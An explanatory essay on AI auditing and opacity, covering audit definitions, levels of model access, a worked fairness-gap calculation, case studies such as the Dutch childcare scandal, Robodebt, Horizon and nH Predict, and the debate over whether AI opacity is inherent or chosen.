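# Can AI be built so that it cannot be audited, and why is opaque AI so common?

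## What is an AI audit, and in what ways can a system be opaque?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems score borrowers, sort job applicants, recommend how long a patient should stay in rehabilitation and answer questions from the public. An AI audit is a systematic check of such a system against a stated claim, rule or standard, by someone able to report what they find. For example, an auditor might test whether a chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks, as its company promises, or whether a hiring system complies with a law against discrimination. Some systems are hard to audit because their workings, data or use remain unknown to people with good reason to know them. Scholars call this opacity. Whether anyone can build an AI system that cannot be audited depends on what auditors need and which of those things a builder or user can take away.

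Most of these systems use machine learning. Engineers gather examples, called training data, and a computer adjusts a mathematical model's numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples. The engineers do not write the decision rules by hand. The organisation that builds a system is its provider, and the organisation that uses it on people is its deployer. If a bank buys a credit-scoring product, the bank is the deployer and the software firm that built the product is the provider. The two may hold quite different evidence about the system.

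### Audit, accountability and auditability

AI audits descend from audit studies, which American social scientists used from the 1960s on to test whether employers and lenders obeyed the new civil rights laws. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and co-author of *Auditing AI*, traces this history and contrasts AI audits with financial ones. A company under financial audit has to hand over its books, whereas an AI auditor usually works from outside, without the company's help, by probing the system and measuring its outputs.

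Others use "audit" for nearly the opposite arrangement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors of the most capable AI systems "deep, secure access to non-public information", including governance records and interviews with staff. Such an audit combines verification, or confirming that a particular claim is true (such as how much computing power a company used to train a model), with evaluation, or measuring the properties of a system or an organisation.

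Both usages assume some distance between the auditor and the people who built the system. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an assessment as an audit only if the assessors are separate from the engineering team, though both may work for the same company. The labels for auditors are less settled. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call an auditor "external" if the company hires it and "third-party" if not. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract "internal". Because the two papers would label the same hired consultancy differently, it is safer to ask who chose the auditor and who pays.

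Accountability is broader than an audit, which may be one part of it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For example, the actor could be a lender and the forum a financial regulator. A lender that merely publishes a report on its responsible use of AI is not accountable in this sense, however much the report discloses, because nobody in particular is examining the lender and no consequences need follow. Bovens counts informal consequences, such as having to answer questions in front of television cameras. Consequences must be possible, but the forum does not have to impose any.

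A system is auditable if it leaves enough evidence, and allows enough access, for an audit to reach a justified conclusion. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from transparency, the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which is whether humans can understand how the system reaches its outputs. Both help an auditor, but a system that has little of either can still be auditable if an independent assessor can access evidence such as documentation, logs and the history of the data.

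An auditor can count how often a hiring model rejects people who meet the employer's stated requirements, even if nobody can explain step by step why it ranks one candidate above another. Conversely, people can know a system's design without being able to tell how it will behave. The social media platform X released the design of its recommendation system without the weights. According to Cen and Alur, readers learned that half of a user's content comes from accounts the user follows. But they could not learn how the system would treat a given post, because two systems with the same design can behave very differently after training. Brundage and colleagues argue that publication will never be enough for the most capable systems, because many details relevant to safety are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret.

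### What an auditor can examine

An auditor can get evidence from the training data, the model itself, the decisions it has produced in use, records of how people built the system, and the people responsible for it.

Records of how a system was built show what its builders designed it to optimize. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's News Feed gave a "reaction" five times the weight of a "like". Facebook's data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were unusually likely to contain misinformation and other low-quality content. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have pushed the company to justify the weighting or drop it.

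An auditor with access to the training data can discover that some population barely appears in it, which is a common source of bias. But the auditor cannot tell from the data alone how the finished model behaves, because one dataset can yield many different models, depending on design choices and even on the initial weights. Determining that requires access to the finished model.

Even a thorough test of a model does not show what happened to real people. For that, an auditor needs case files and logs, which can be plentiful but lack the information an audit requires. For example, New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, and its rules forbid auditors to infer a candidate's race or sex when the records don't include it. An employer that never asked candidates for this information may have thousands of records but no usable sample. Interviews and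 internal correspondence can provide evidence of intent, which matters under much of American law and cannot be established by inspecting a model.

Auditors can have different degrees of access to the model itself. The table follows the scheme in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024).

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
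|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and sees outputs, nothing more | Standard tests; attempts by hand to provoke failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information too, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs | Searches for failures that use those probabilities as a guide |
| White-box | All parameters and activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an output), and the freedom to train the model further | Study of internal mechanisms; more efficient searches for failures; a search for dormant harmful abilities |
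| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data, results of the company's own tests | Tracing a fault to a dataset or to a developer's decision |

Outside-the-box access differs in kind from access to the model itself, because an auditor who can read every weight in a model still cannot tell from the weights alone how the developers chose their data.

Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to inspecting every component as well. They regard the crash test as the minimum for a meaningful audit. Black-box testing exposes no trade secrets, works on any design, and examines the system the public will use, provided the company doesn't substitute a better-behaved one. Casper and colleagues emphasize what it misses. Auditors can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so they miss rare failures. If they see only final outputs, they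 also cannot tell whether the model is safe or whether a separate filter is catching its worst answers. Cen and Alur partly agree, accepting that black-box access is insufficient for some purposes.

### Three causes of opacity

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, divided opacity by its cause.

One cause of opacity is deliberate secrecy. For example, a landlord might reject a tenant because of a screening score. The company that sells the score knows how it works but won't disclose the formula, which it calls a trade secret.

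A system can also be opaque to people who lack the expertise to understand it. Giving the same tenant the full source code would help very little unless the tenant could program.

The last source of opacity is the scale and complexity of machine learning. An email filter may weigh tens of thousands of words and other signals before it marks a message as junk. Its engineers can look up every number in the filter and still be unable to explain briefly and accurately why a particular wedding invitation went into the junk folder.

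Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, restated the division in 2026 in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* and proposed a response to each cause. He argues that when the cause is secrecy, someone should ask whether the stated reason for it is sound. When people lack the expertise to understand a system, an expert should interpret it for them. When a system is too complex to explain fully, people should get the partial accounts that are still possible, such as what data went in, how the engineers tested the system and how often it errs.

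Some of these obstacles hinder an auditor far more than others. A competent auditor brings the missing expertise. Complexity makes it harder to explain a system's decisions, but interferes much less with counting its outcomes, and people disagree about how far it makes opacity unavoidable. Secrecy can stop an audit before it starts, because the auditor needs what the secret's owner holds. One obstacle can also be used to hide another, as when a vendor blames complexity but the real obstacle is a clause in a contract. Cofone's test is to look at the question being asked. For example, complexity is not a valid reason for refusing to say how many people in each group the system approved.

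### A lender's model and 400 applicants

Approval counts by group are among the least sensitive data an auditor can request. They expose no code and are very hard to manipulate. Suppose an auditor draws 400 past applicants at random from a lender's files, 200 from each of two groups, and looks up what the lender's model decided. The model approved 120 people in group A (60%) and 96 in group B (48%).

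The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups in the share who receive the favourable decision. With Ŷ = 1 for an approval and G for the applicant's group,

gap = | P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B) |

which here comes to 0.60 − 0.48 = 0.12.

That figure describes 400 people, and the auditor wants to know about everyone the model judges. An observed gap is an estimate from a finite sample, as Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, insist, and another 400 applicants would have given another number. The standard error measures how much such estimates vary from one sample to the next:

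SE = √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 200) ≈ 0.049

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, which gives 0.12 ± 0.097, or roughly 0.02 to 0.22. Allowing for sampling error alone, the gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2 percentage points, which many people would consider unimportant, to 22, which almost everyone would take seriously.

To halve the width of the interval the auditor needs four times as many applicants. A look inside the model would probably help less. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes, then trained a second kind of model, a probe, to estimate each gap from between 4 and 100 queries. More queries and a larger probe improved the estimates more than deeper access did. (For catching a developer who falsifies the model's answers,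 access was decisive.)

The auditor's conclusion also depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which a starting presumption stands until the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. Suppose the rule allows a gap of up to 0.05. If the auditor must prove a breach, the 400 files are not strong enough evidence, because with a true gap of exactly 0.05, a sample gap of 0.12 or more would occur about 8% of the time, above the customary 5% cut-off. If the lender must prove compliance, it fails badly, because the estimated gap is more than double the limit. The conclusion can also change with the measure used. American auditors of hiring tools often apply a "four-fifths rule", which compares the groups' success rates as a ratio. Here 0.48 divided by 0.60 is four-fifths, so the lender would be exactly at that rule's threshold.

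The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It does not explain why the rates differ (group A may simply have higher incomes). It is also valid only if the lender did not pick the files and the decisions in them are the ones real applicants received. If the decisions are not the real ones, the lender has engaged in audit manipulation.

### From finding to consequence

Fan and Wang list four things an organisation might do about a measured gap: correct the model, collect more data, keep watching, or do nothing. The right choice depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could reverse it, and an auditor cannot learn either from the gap alone. The auditor also usually cannot make the lender choose. Bovens observed the same of public audit offices, which can expose waste and propose improvements but mostly cannot enforce them. For that, Parliament has to press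 the minister, who has to press the agency.

With AI, that chain often fails to form. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022 and also examined work by journalists, regulators, law firms, consultancies and campaign groups. Only some of the audits led to results such as a changed product, a penalty or a new rule. Among academic audits of products and models, only 14% used the word "accountability" in their abstracts.

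One of the earliest known audits of this sort did reach a regulator with the power to act on it. American Airlines developed SABRE, a reservation system for travel agents, in 1960. Rival airlines noticed that their flights were repeatedly missing from its search results, and they compiled data on the pattern. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983. By Metaxa's account in the Penn Engineering interview, the president of American Airlines cheerfully agreed that the system favoured the company and said that was why the company had built it. The Board eventually banned the practice, known as "display bias", in SABRE and similar systems.

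## Which systems used on the public could not be checked, and how were they exposed?

When a regulator asked, the president of American Airlines admitted what SABRE did. Later systems were much harder to examine. Five of them, used to decide questions of welfare, criminal guilt and medical care, harmed people for years while outsiders tried to find out what the software was doing.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

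The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare costs. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to choose which applications its staff should check by hand. Engineers had trained the model on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and it gave each new application a risk score between 0 and 1. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), one of the inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and non-citizens got higher scores. The official who received a high-scoring application got no reasons for the score, and parents did not know the model existed.

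A check could ruin a family. Officials reclaimed a whole year's allowance, which could be tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. They refused payment plans to parents they had labelled grossly negligent. Some parents asked for their files to find out what they had done wrong, and received pages of blacked-out text.

It took many people to expose this. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, noticed that clients of one childminding agency were all losing their allowance. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of about 230 families in 2017. Reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding documents. The Dutch Data Protection Authority could go further because it had the legal power to inspect the tax authority's records. In 2020 it reported that the tax authority had processed applicants'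 nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way, and it later imposed a fine of €2.75 million. One of the most damaging documents was an internal memo from March 2017, in which Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote that the authority had treated parents wrongly and should compensate them. Parliament did not see the memo until 2020.

A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that December, and Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Not all of them were harmed because of the risk model. Fraud teams also pursued whole childminding agencies at once, and the all-or-nothing repayment rule came from how officials and the highest administrative court interpreted the law. Publishing the model would have exposed its use of nationality much sooner, but it would not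 have changed the repayment rule.

### Robodebt

From 2015, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme compared the earnings that welfare recipients had reported with their income in tax records. Benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax records gave only a yearly total. The scheme used no machine learning. Its central step was to divide that total by 26 and treat the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

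Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and lives on benefits for the other 13, truthfully reporting no income. The yearly total is A$13,000, so the average is A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of the real rules), the calculated overpayment is

(500 − 100) × 0.5 × 13 = A$2,600

The student's true debt is zero. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady incomes, and people on benefits often have irregular ones.

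Anyone who knew the method could have found the error by hand, but the letters did not explain the method. The government asked recipients to prove what they had earned, sometimes years earlier, and many no longer had the payslips. It also kept its legal position from the public. In 2014 lawyers in the social services department had advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals later reached the same view, including Terry Carney in 2017. But the tribunal did not publish such rulings, and the government neither appealed against them nor changed the scheme, so each ruling helped only the person who had brought the case.

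A test case brought by Victoria Legal Aid on behalf of Deanna Amato ended the practice. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that her debt was unlawful. By then it had raised about A$1.7 billion in such debts against some 433,000 people. A Royal Commission, which could compel officials to testify and produce documents, reported in 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that officials had misled the Ombudsman who investigated the scheme in 2017. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for money. The government refunded what it had collected, paid A$112 million to settle a class action, and in September 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

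### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Horizon, the accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office, did not use machine learning either. It calculated how much cash each branch should hold. If a branch held less, the subpostmaster who ran it had to make up the difference, and the Post Office, which could bring its own prosecutions, often treated the shortfall as a crime. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) cites reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon. There were only 90 convictions in the 11 years before 1999, most of them after the Post Office first used Horizon in 1996.

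The law made this evidence very hard to question. Under an act of 1984, prosecutors had to show that a computer was working properly before a court could admit its output. The Post Office wanted the rule repealed because prosecutions might fail on a technicality. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and the repeal took effect in 2000. The Law Gazette wrote that the Post Office "got its way". Courts then presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A Ministry of Justice consultation, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), describes the principle as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

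Hardly any subpostmaster could show that Horizon had malfunctioned. The barrister Paul Marshall said in Computer Weekly that the presumption that computers work correctly left defendants to explain Horizon's problems to a jury when they could point only to their shortfalls. Fujitsu held the evidence of a fault. It kept a log of known errors, and its staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Post Office resisted handing over the log and for years denied that remote access was possible.

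*Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. Proof came a decade later, after 555 claimants led by Alan Bates sued the Post Office and their experts could examine the error log. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls and compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat". In Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Beamish, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, said the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money on its defence.

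Parliament quashed the convictions by statute in 2024, after a television drama had made the case famous, but some people had to wait longer. In a speech reprinted by Parallel Parliament (2026), a website of parliamentary records, Beamish described a postmistress in Northumberland whom the Post Office prosecuted in 1998. She did not receive the letter overturning her conviction until February 2026. The Post Office is also opposing the first appeal over Capture, a faulty program that branches ran from floppy disks before Horizon. When Beamish first raised Capture, the Post Office told him it held no information about the program.

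Reform of the presumption has been slow. The ministry asked a group of experts for proposals, which the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies published in *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020). The ministry's own call for evidence came years later and closed in April 2025. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti moved an amendment to abolish the presumption. It would have required courts to be satisfied that computer evidence was reliable before admitting it, unless the evidence was unchallenged or could not reasonably be challenged. She withdrew the amendment after the minister promised to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure.

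The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, is wary of requiring proof, in every case with computer output, that the computer worked. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record members discussing the "potentially severe consequences". The worry is serious because almost every prosecution now includes phone records, timestamps or bank data, but it applies less to Chakrabarti's version, which would have required proof only after a reasonable challenge. Hansard records Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner, telling the Lords that France, Germany and India are all much stricter about computer evidence and that their criminal courts still function.

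The committee approved draft rules about hearsay and direct evidence from computers, and ministers were to consult the peers who had spoken in the debate. But the amendments it made the following month, in *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, did not change the existing part on hearsay. The presumption survives whether or not the draft rules take effect. The drafts also don't clearly answer Baroness Kidron's question in the debate about how people can contest a computer's evidence without proper access to the system it came from.

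A competent programmer with the right records could have understood both Horizon and Robodebt, but their victims didn't have those records. Simple software can therefore be as unaccountable as a neural network, the kind of machine-learning model behind today's chatbots. Nobody can read a neural network's millions or billions of parameters like a set of rules. Laws that cover only "AI" may miss systems like Horizon and Robodebt, depending on how they define the term.

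### Welfare fraud models in Sweden and France

Parents in Sweden can claim a benefit when they stay home with a sick child. Since 2013, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency has used a machine learning model to score these claims for the risk of fraud or error. Claimants with the highest scores were referred to investigators, who could look through their social media accounts, request data from schools and banks, and question neighbours.

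Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked the agency how the model worked. It refused to disclose even basic facts, saying fraudsters could use them to avoid detection. So the reporters went to the inspectorate that supervises social insurance, which had studied the model for a report in 2018 and still had data on about 6,000 people the agency had investigated in 2017. The model had picked some of them, and the agency had picked the rest at random.

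The random group made an audit possible. If an agency investigates only the people its model flags, an outsider can count how many of them did something wrong but cannot tell how the model treats everyone else. With the random group, the reporters could estimate how often the model flagged people who had made no mistake, and whether that rate differed between groups. *Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, published in November 2024, reported that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree, and was more likely to flag them wrongly. The reporters did this without seeing the code or a list of the model's inputs.

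The number of people the system harmed over the years is unknown because the 6,000 cases all come from a single year. The inspectorate had concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat people equally, but the agency disputed the analysis and kept using the model. After the journalists published, the agency again maintained that the system complied with Swedish law, while Amnesty called for an immediate end to its use.

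France's national family benefits fund, which pays housing and income support among other benefits, scores more than 13 million households for the risk of overpayment. In 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the source code of two older versions of the model. It was a fairly simple formula in which a low income, unemployment or an address in a poor district raised the score. The group could calculate scores for invented families and see which ones the formula rated as high risk, but it had no data on real outcomes, so it could not measure how often the fund investigated people who had not been overpaid. In October 2024 fifteen organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring.

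### The litigation over nH Predict

In the United States the best-known dispute of this kind concerns a private insurer. UnitedHealth runs Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the public health insurance for older Americans. Its subsidiary naviHealth owns nH Predict, which compares a patient leaving hospital with a database of about six million earlier patients and estimates how many days of rehabilitation the patient will need. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, tells the story of the lead plaintiff. Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. (Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive, is a prominent critic of the industry.)

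Patients learned that their coverage was ending but could not see the estimate's role in the decision. The health news site STAT revealed that role in 2023, partly from internal documents. According to Potter, the documents showed that naviHealth wanted patients' stays to fall within 1% of the projected number of days, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, said in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that the tool is "used as a guide" to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

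Many reports cite a "90% error rate" for nH Predict. The figure comes from the plaintiffs' complaint, which alleges that about 0.2% of patients appealed against a denial and that about 90% of those appeals succeeded. The 90% is therefore a success rate for appeals rather than an error rate for all denials. Out of 10,000 denials, patients would appeal 20 and win 18, and the other 9,980 would go unreviewed. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the true rate of wrongful denials is lower than 90%, though it could still be very high. To find the true rate, an auditor would need doctors to review a random sample of denials.

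A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But new targets and staff came with the model, so the figure doesn't show how much of the increase was due to the model's estimates.

The lawsuit has forced UnitedHealth to disclose some of its records, but only to the plaintiffs. They sued in November 2023. The judge dismissed several claims but let them argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgement.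 The company must also hand over the records of its internal AI Review Board, the names of the board's members, and documents on how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care. UnitedHealth may withhold the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind the tool because the judge was not persuaded that they were relevant to the breach-of-contract claim.

The judge was probably right on the question before the court, which was whether a doctor or a program made the decisions. Emails, staff targets and sworn testimony are better evidence of how the program was used than its code is. But the ruling means the case could end, whoever wins, before any outsider has tested whether nH Predict's estimates are accurate.

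The dispute is far from a verdict. UnitedHealth got an extra month, to 29 April, to produce the records, some of them nearly nine years old, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to file expert evidence on whether they may sue on behalf of everyone affected. In August UnitedHealth asked to add a defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which can block damages claims over prices that a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs object that the deadline for amendments had passed more than a year earlier (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). The court has not yet decided whether the case can proceed as a class action, so the number of people with a claim remains unknown. Humana, another large insurer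 that used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

### What researchers found when they had the data

Seven years earlier, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had examined another Optum product under far better conditions in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. American health systems used the product to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. The researchers had records from a large teaching hospital that used it, including the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, the inputs to those scores, and the patients' later illnesses and costs. They also knew what the model predicted.

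The researchers compared Black and white patients with the same score and counted their chronic illnesses. If the score measured need equally well for both groups, the counts should have matched. But at the score where the hospital automatically considered patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8.

The researchers could also say why. The model predicted future spending, and the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients who were equally ill. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so it would have passed a test of accuracy alone. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) write in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that the model "was competently predicting the wrong thing". If patients had been selected by illness instead, the share of Black patients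 among those chosen would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. Neither Obermeyer's team nor the Swedish reporters needed to inspect a model's inner workings. The reporters could show only that a disparity existed, but Obermeyer's team found its cause and a remedy because they also knew what the model was built to predict and had patients' medical outcomes.

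### Amsterdam's open experiment

After the childcare scandal, the city of Amsterdam tried to build a welfare fraud model that people could check from the start. The model, called Smart Check, was meant to flag applications for income support that deserved a closer look. Its designers chose a type of model whose reasoning people can read, gave it 15 inputs, and left out nationality and gender. They hired consultants, sought advice from academics, and presented the plan to the Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients. The city later opened its records to Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw*, which published a joint account in June 2025.

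Early tests found that the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The team reweighted the training examples, and the disparity nearly disappeared. In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications for three months, and this time it was biased against Dutch nationals and women. Smart Check also flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that merited investigation. The city abandoned it that November.

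Openness exposed the failure within months, before the city had used the model at scale, and gave other cities evidence they would not otherwise have had. But being able to read the model did not make it work, because past investigations turned out to be a poor guide to new applications. The city also consulted the Participation Council, but went ahead with the pilot even though the council had opposed the project.

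### How long the opacity lasted

Each date range in the table starts when the system was first used and ends when outsiders established its main fault or, for nH Predict, its role in decisions.

| System | Type | What prevented checking | What opened it | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch risk model | Machine learning | Secrecy; scores without reasons | A regulator with access to records | 2013–2020 |
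| Robodebt | Division of yearly income | Unexplained letters; secret legal advice | A test case, then a Royal Commission | 2015–2019 |
| Horizon | Accounting software | Withheld error logs; the legal presumption | A group lawsuit | 1996–2019 |
| Swedish fraud model | Machine learning | Secrecy about inputs and results | Data from a second public body | 2013–2024 |
| nH Predict | Predictive model | Commercial secrecy; disputed role | Journalists, then court orders | 2019–2023; accuracy still untested |

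Of Burrell's three causes of opacity, secrecy was present in all five cases. Lack of expertise made the systems even harder to check, most obviously for subpostmasters who had to work out software faults from their effects. Complexity mattered least. It may partly explain why Dutch officials received scores without reasons, but anyone with access to the list of inputs could have seen that it included the applicant's nationality.

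Victims, their lawyers and reporters usually noticed the problem first. Except in Sweden, finding out what had gone wrong required someone who could compel the operator to produce records, and victims did not benefit from that power until late. Most had little money to fight with. According to Hansard, Baroness Hamwee, who sat on a Lords committee that studied new technology in the justice system, recalled a witness telling it that the subject was "high-volume data that is mostly about poor people".

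The delays in the table, between 4 and 23 years, may well understate the problem, because they come only from systems that somebody exposed.

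## Is opacity inherent in AI, or do builders decide on it?

In all five cases, secrecy did more than complexity to prevent checking. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who has written about the ethics of AI since the 1990s, thinks the same is true of AI in general. She argues that people can build any AI system to leave the evidence an audit needs, so if a system leaves none, someone either chose that or was careless. Critics answer that machine learning produces systems whose behaviour nobody chose and nobody can explain, however careful the builders are. Lawmakers can simply require auditable systems if Bryson is right, but may have to bar some systems from some decisions if her critics are.

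### Bryson's argument

Bryson's *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives the fullest version of this argument. People make AI systems on purpose. At the very least, someone has to decide what information goes in, what comes out, and where and how the computation runs. The people who make these systems are therefore responsible for them by default.

Bryson argues that a machine learning system is still designed, even though the computer finds the patterns itself, because only part of the design is automated. The engineers of a hiring model, for example, choose a learning algorithm and the past applications it will learn from. They decide when the model is good enough to release, which tests will determine that, and whether to keep testing if the model goes on learning in use. They can write down all these decisions, and their software can log much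 of the work automatically.

Bryson then notes that when auditors examine a company, they look for records, and perhaps witnesses, indicating that people followed the proper procedures. They never ask how the employees' brain cells work, and Bryson sees no reason to demand more of AI. She points out that the law regulates cycling in traffic without anyone having to understand the physics of torque. She adds that even the most obscure system can be tested as a black box. If its outputs vary by chance, statistics can give the probability of each, which is how courts already deal with the outcomes of medical treatment.

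A missing audit trail is therefore somebody's doing. Bryson suggests that the law could treat a failure to provide for accountability as negligence, like any other sloppy manufacturing. If an organisation obscures its processes unnecessarily, the law could treat that as a deliberate and culpable evasion of responsibility. Carelessness is usually easier to prove in court than a motive. Bryson's earlier essay *No One Should Trust AI* (2018) proposes holding organisations liable for damage unless they can prove that they took due care, which would make it easier still for an injured person to win a case. This would roughly reverse the presumption that helped to convict the subpostmasters.

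All of this concerns what builders are able to do. Bryson accepts that many of them do not keep such records.

### Kroll on inscrutability and power

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), Joshua Kroll reaches a similar conclusion from software engineering. He thinks it is a category error to call a computer system inscrutable, because the description really applies to the people who control it. Any organisation that uses a system must have had some reason to believe it was fit for the job, and others can ask for that reason and judge whether it was a good one.

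Kroll's example is online advertising. It may be hard to say why a particular person saw an advert at a given moment, but the company running the system knows what it is for and measures clicks closely because its profits depend on them. In his view, the company could also have built the system to account for each advert and chose not to.

Kroll describes two ways to understand a system without tracing its inner workings. One is to study its design, including what the builders wanted, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. The other is to measure its inputs, its outputs and its effects on people. The people who control a system can usually do both, while the people it affects can usually do neither and have no way to insist on it. This is why Kroll says that opacity comes from power. The Dutch childcare scandal fits this description well, since officials had the list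 of inputs and parents got blacked-out pages. Kroll adds that even when the data are available, a system can stay opaque in practice if the authorities who could act on them don't.

Kroll harshly criticizes builders who run learning software over whatever data they have without asking what the result should capture, and he calls putting inadequate technology into use malpractice. For example, a credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers tend to repay. A competent reviewer would reject that model, because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy.

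But he concedes more than his title suggests. He accepts that learned models are generally difficult to understand mechanically, that mathematics limits what anyone can establish by analysing software, and that no audit is guaranteed to uncover a system's whole mechanism. He argues that engineers can design systems to avoid these limits, but that claim is about systems people could build. Someone who has already built one without thinking about audits may have nothing to disclose that would make it understandable.

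### The case that opacity is inherent

If a company records everything on Bryson's list, an auditor can find out from those records what the engineers did, but not what the model learned. Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, mentions an audit of a model for screening CVs. The audit found that the model's two most important signs of a good employee were being named Jared and having played lacrosse at high school. Design documents would not have contained that rule, because the engineers didn't write it.

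That rule was short enough to state once somebody had found it, but a large neural network may contain no short rule. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, calls this natural opacity. Court orders can overcome secrecy and experts can supply missing knowledge, but neither helps if the builders don't know the answer themselves. In 2016 Google's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and its programmers could not explain how it had arrived at its strategies. Lee said that in their first game the program made a move no human would have played, and that people saw only later how the move had prepared its victory.

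The engineer Tshilidzi Marwala goes further in *Rational Opacity*, a May 2026 essay published by United Nations University. He uses the term "rational opacity" to mean that some of the most consequential decisions in public life now come from processes that nobody can fully explain, including the engineers who built them. He considers this a structural feature of systems designed to push optimisation to its limits. The argument is that a model restricted to reasoning people can follow may have to ignore useful patterns that they can't. The builder would then have to choose between an opaque system and a worse one, and a law that treated the opaque one as negligent would penalise the better product.

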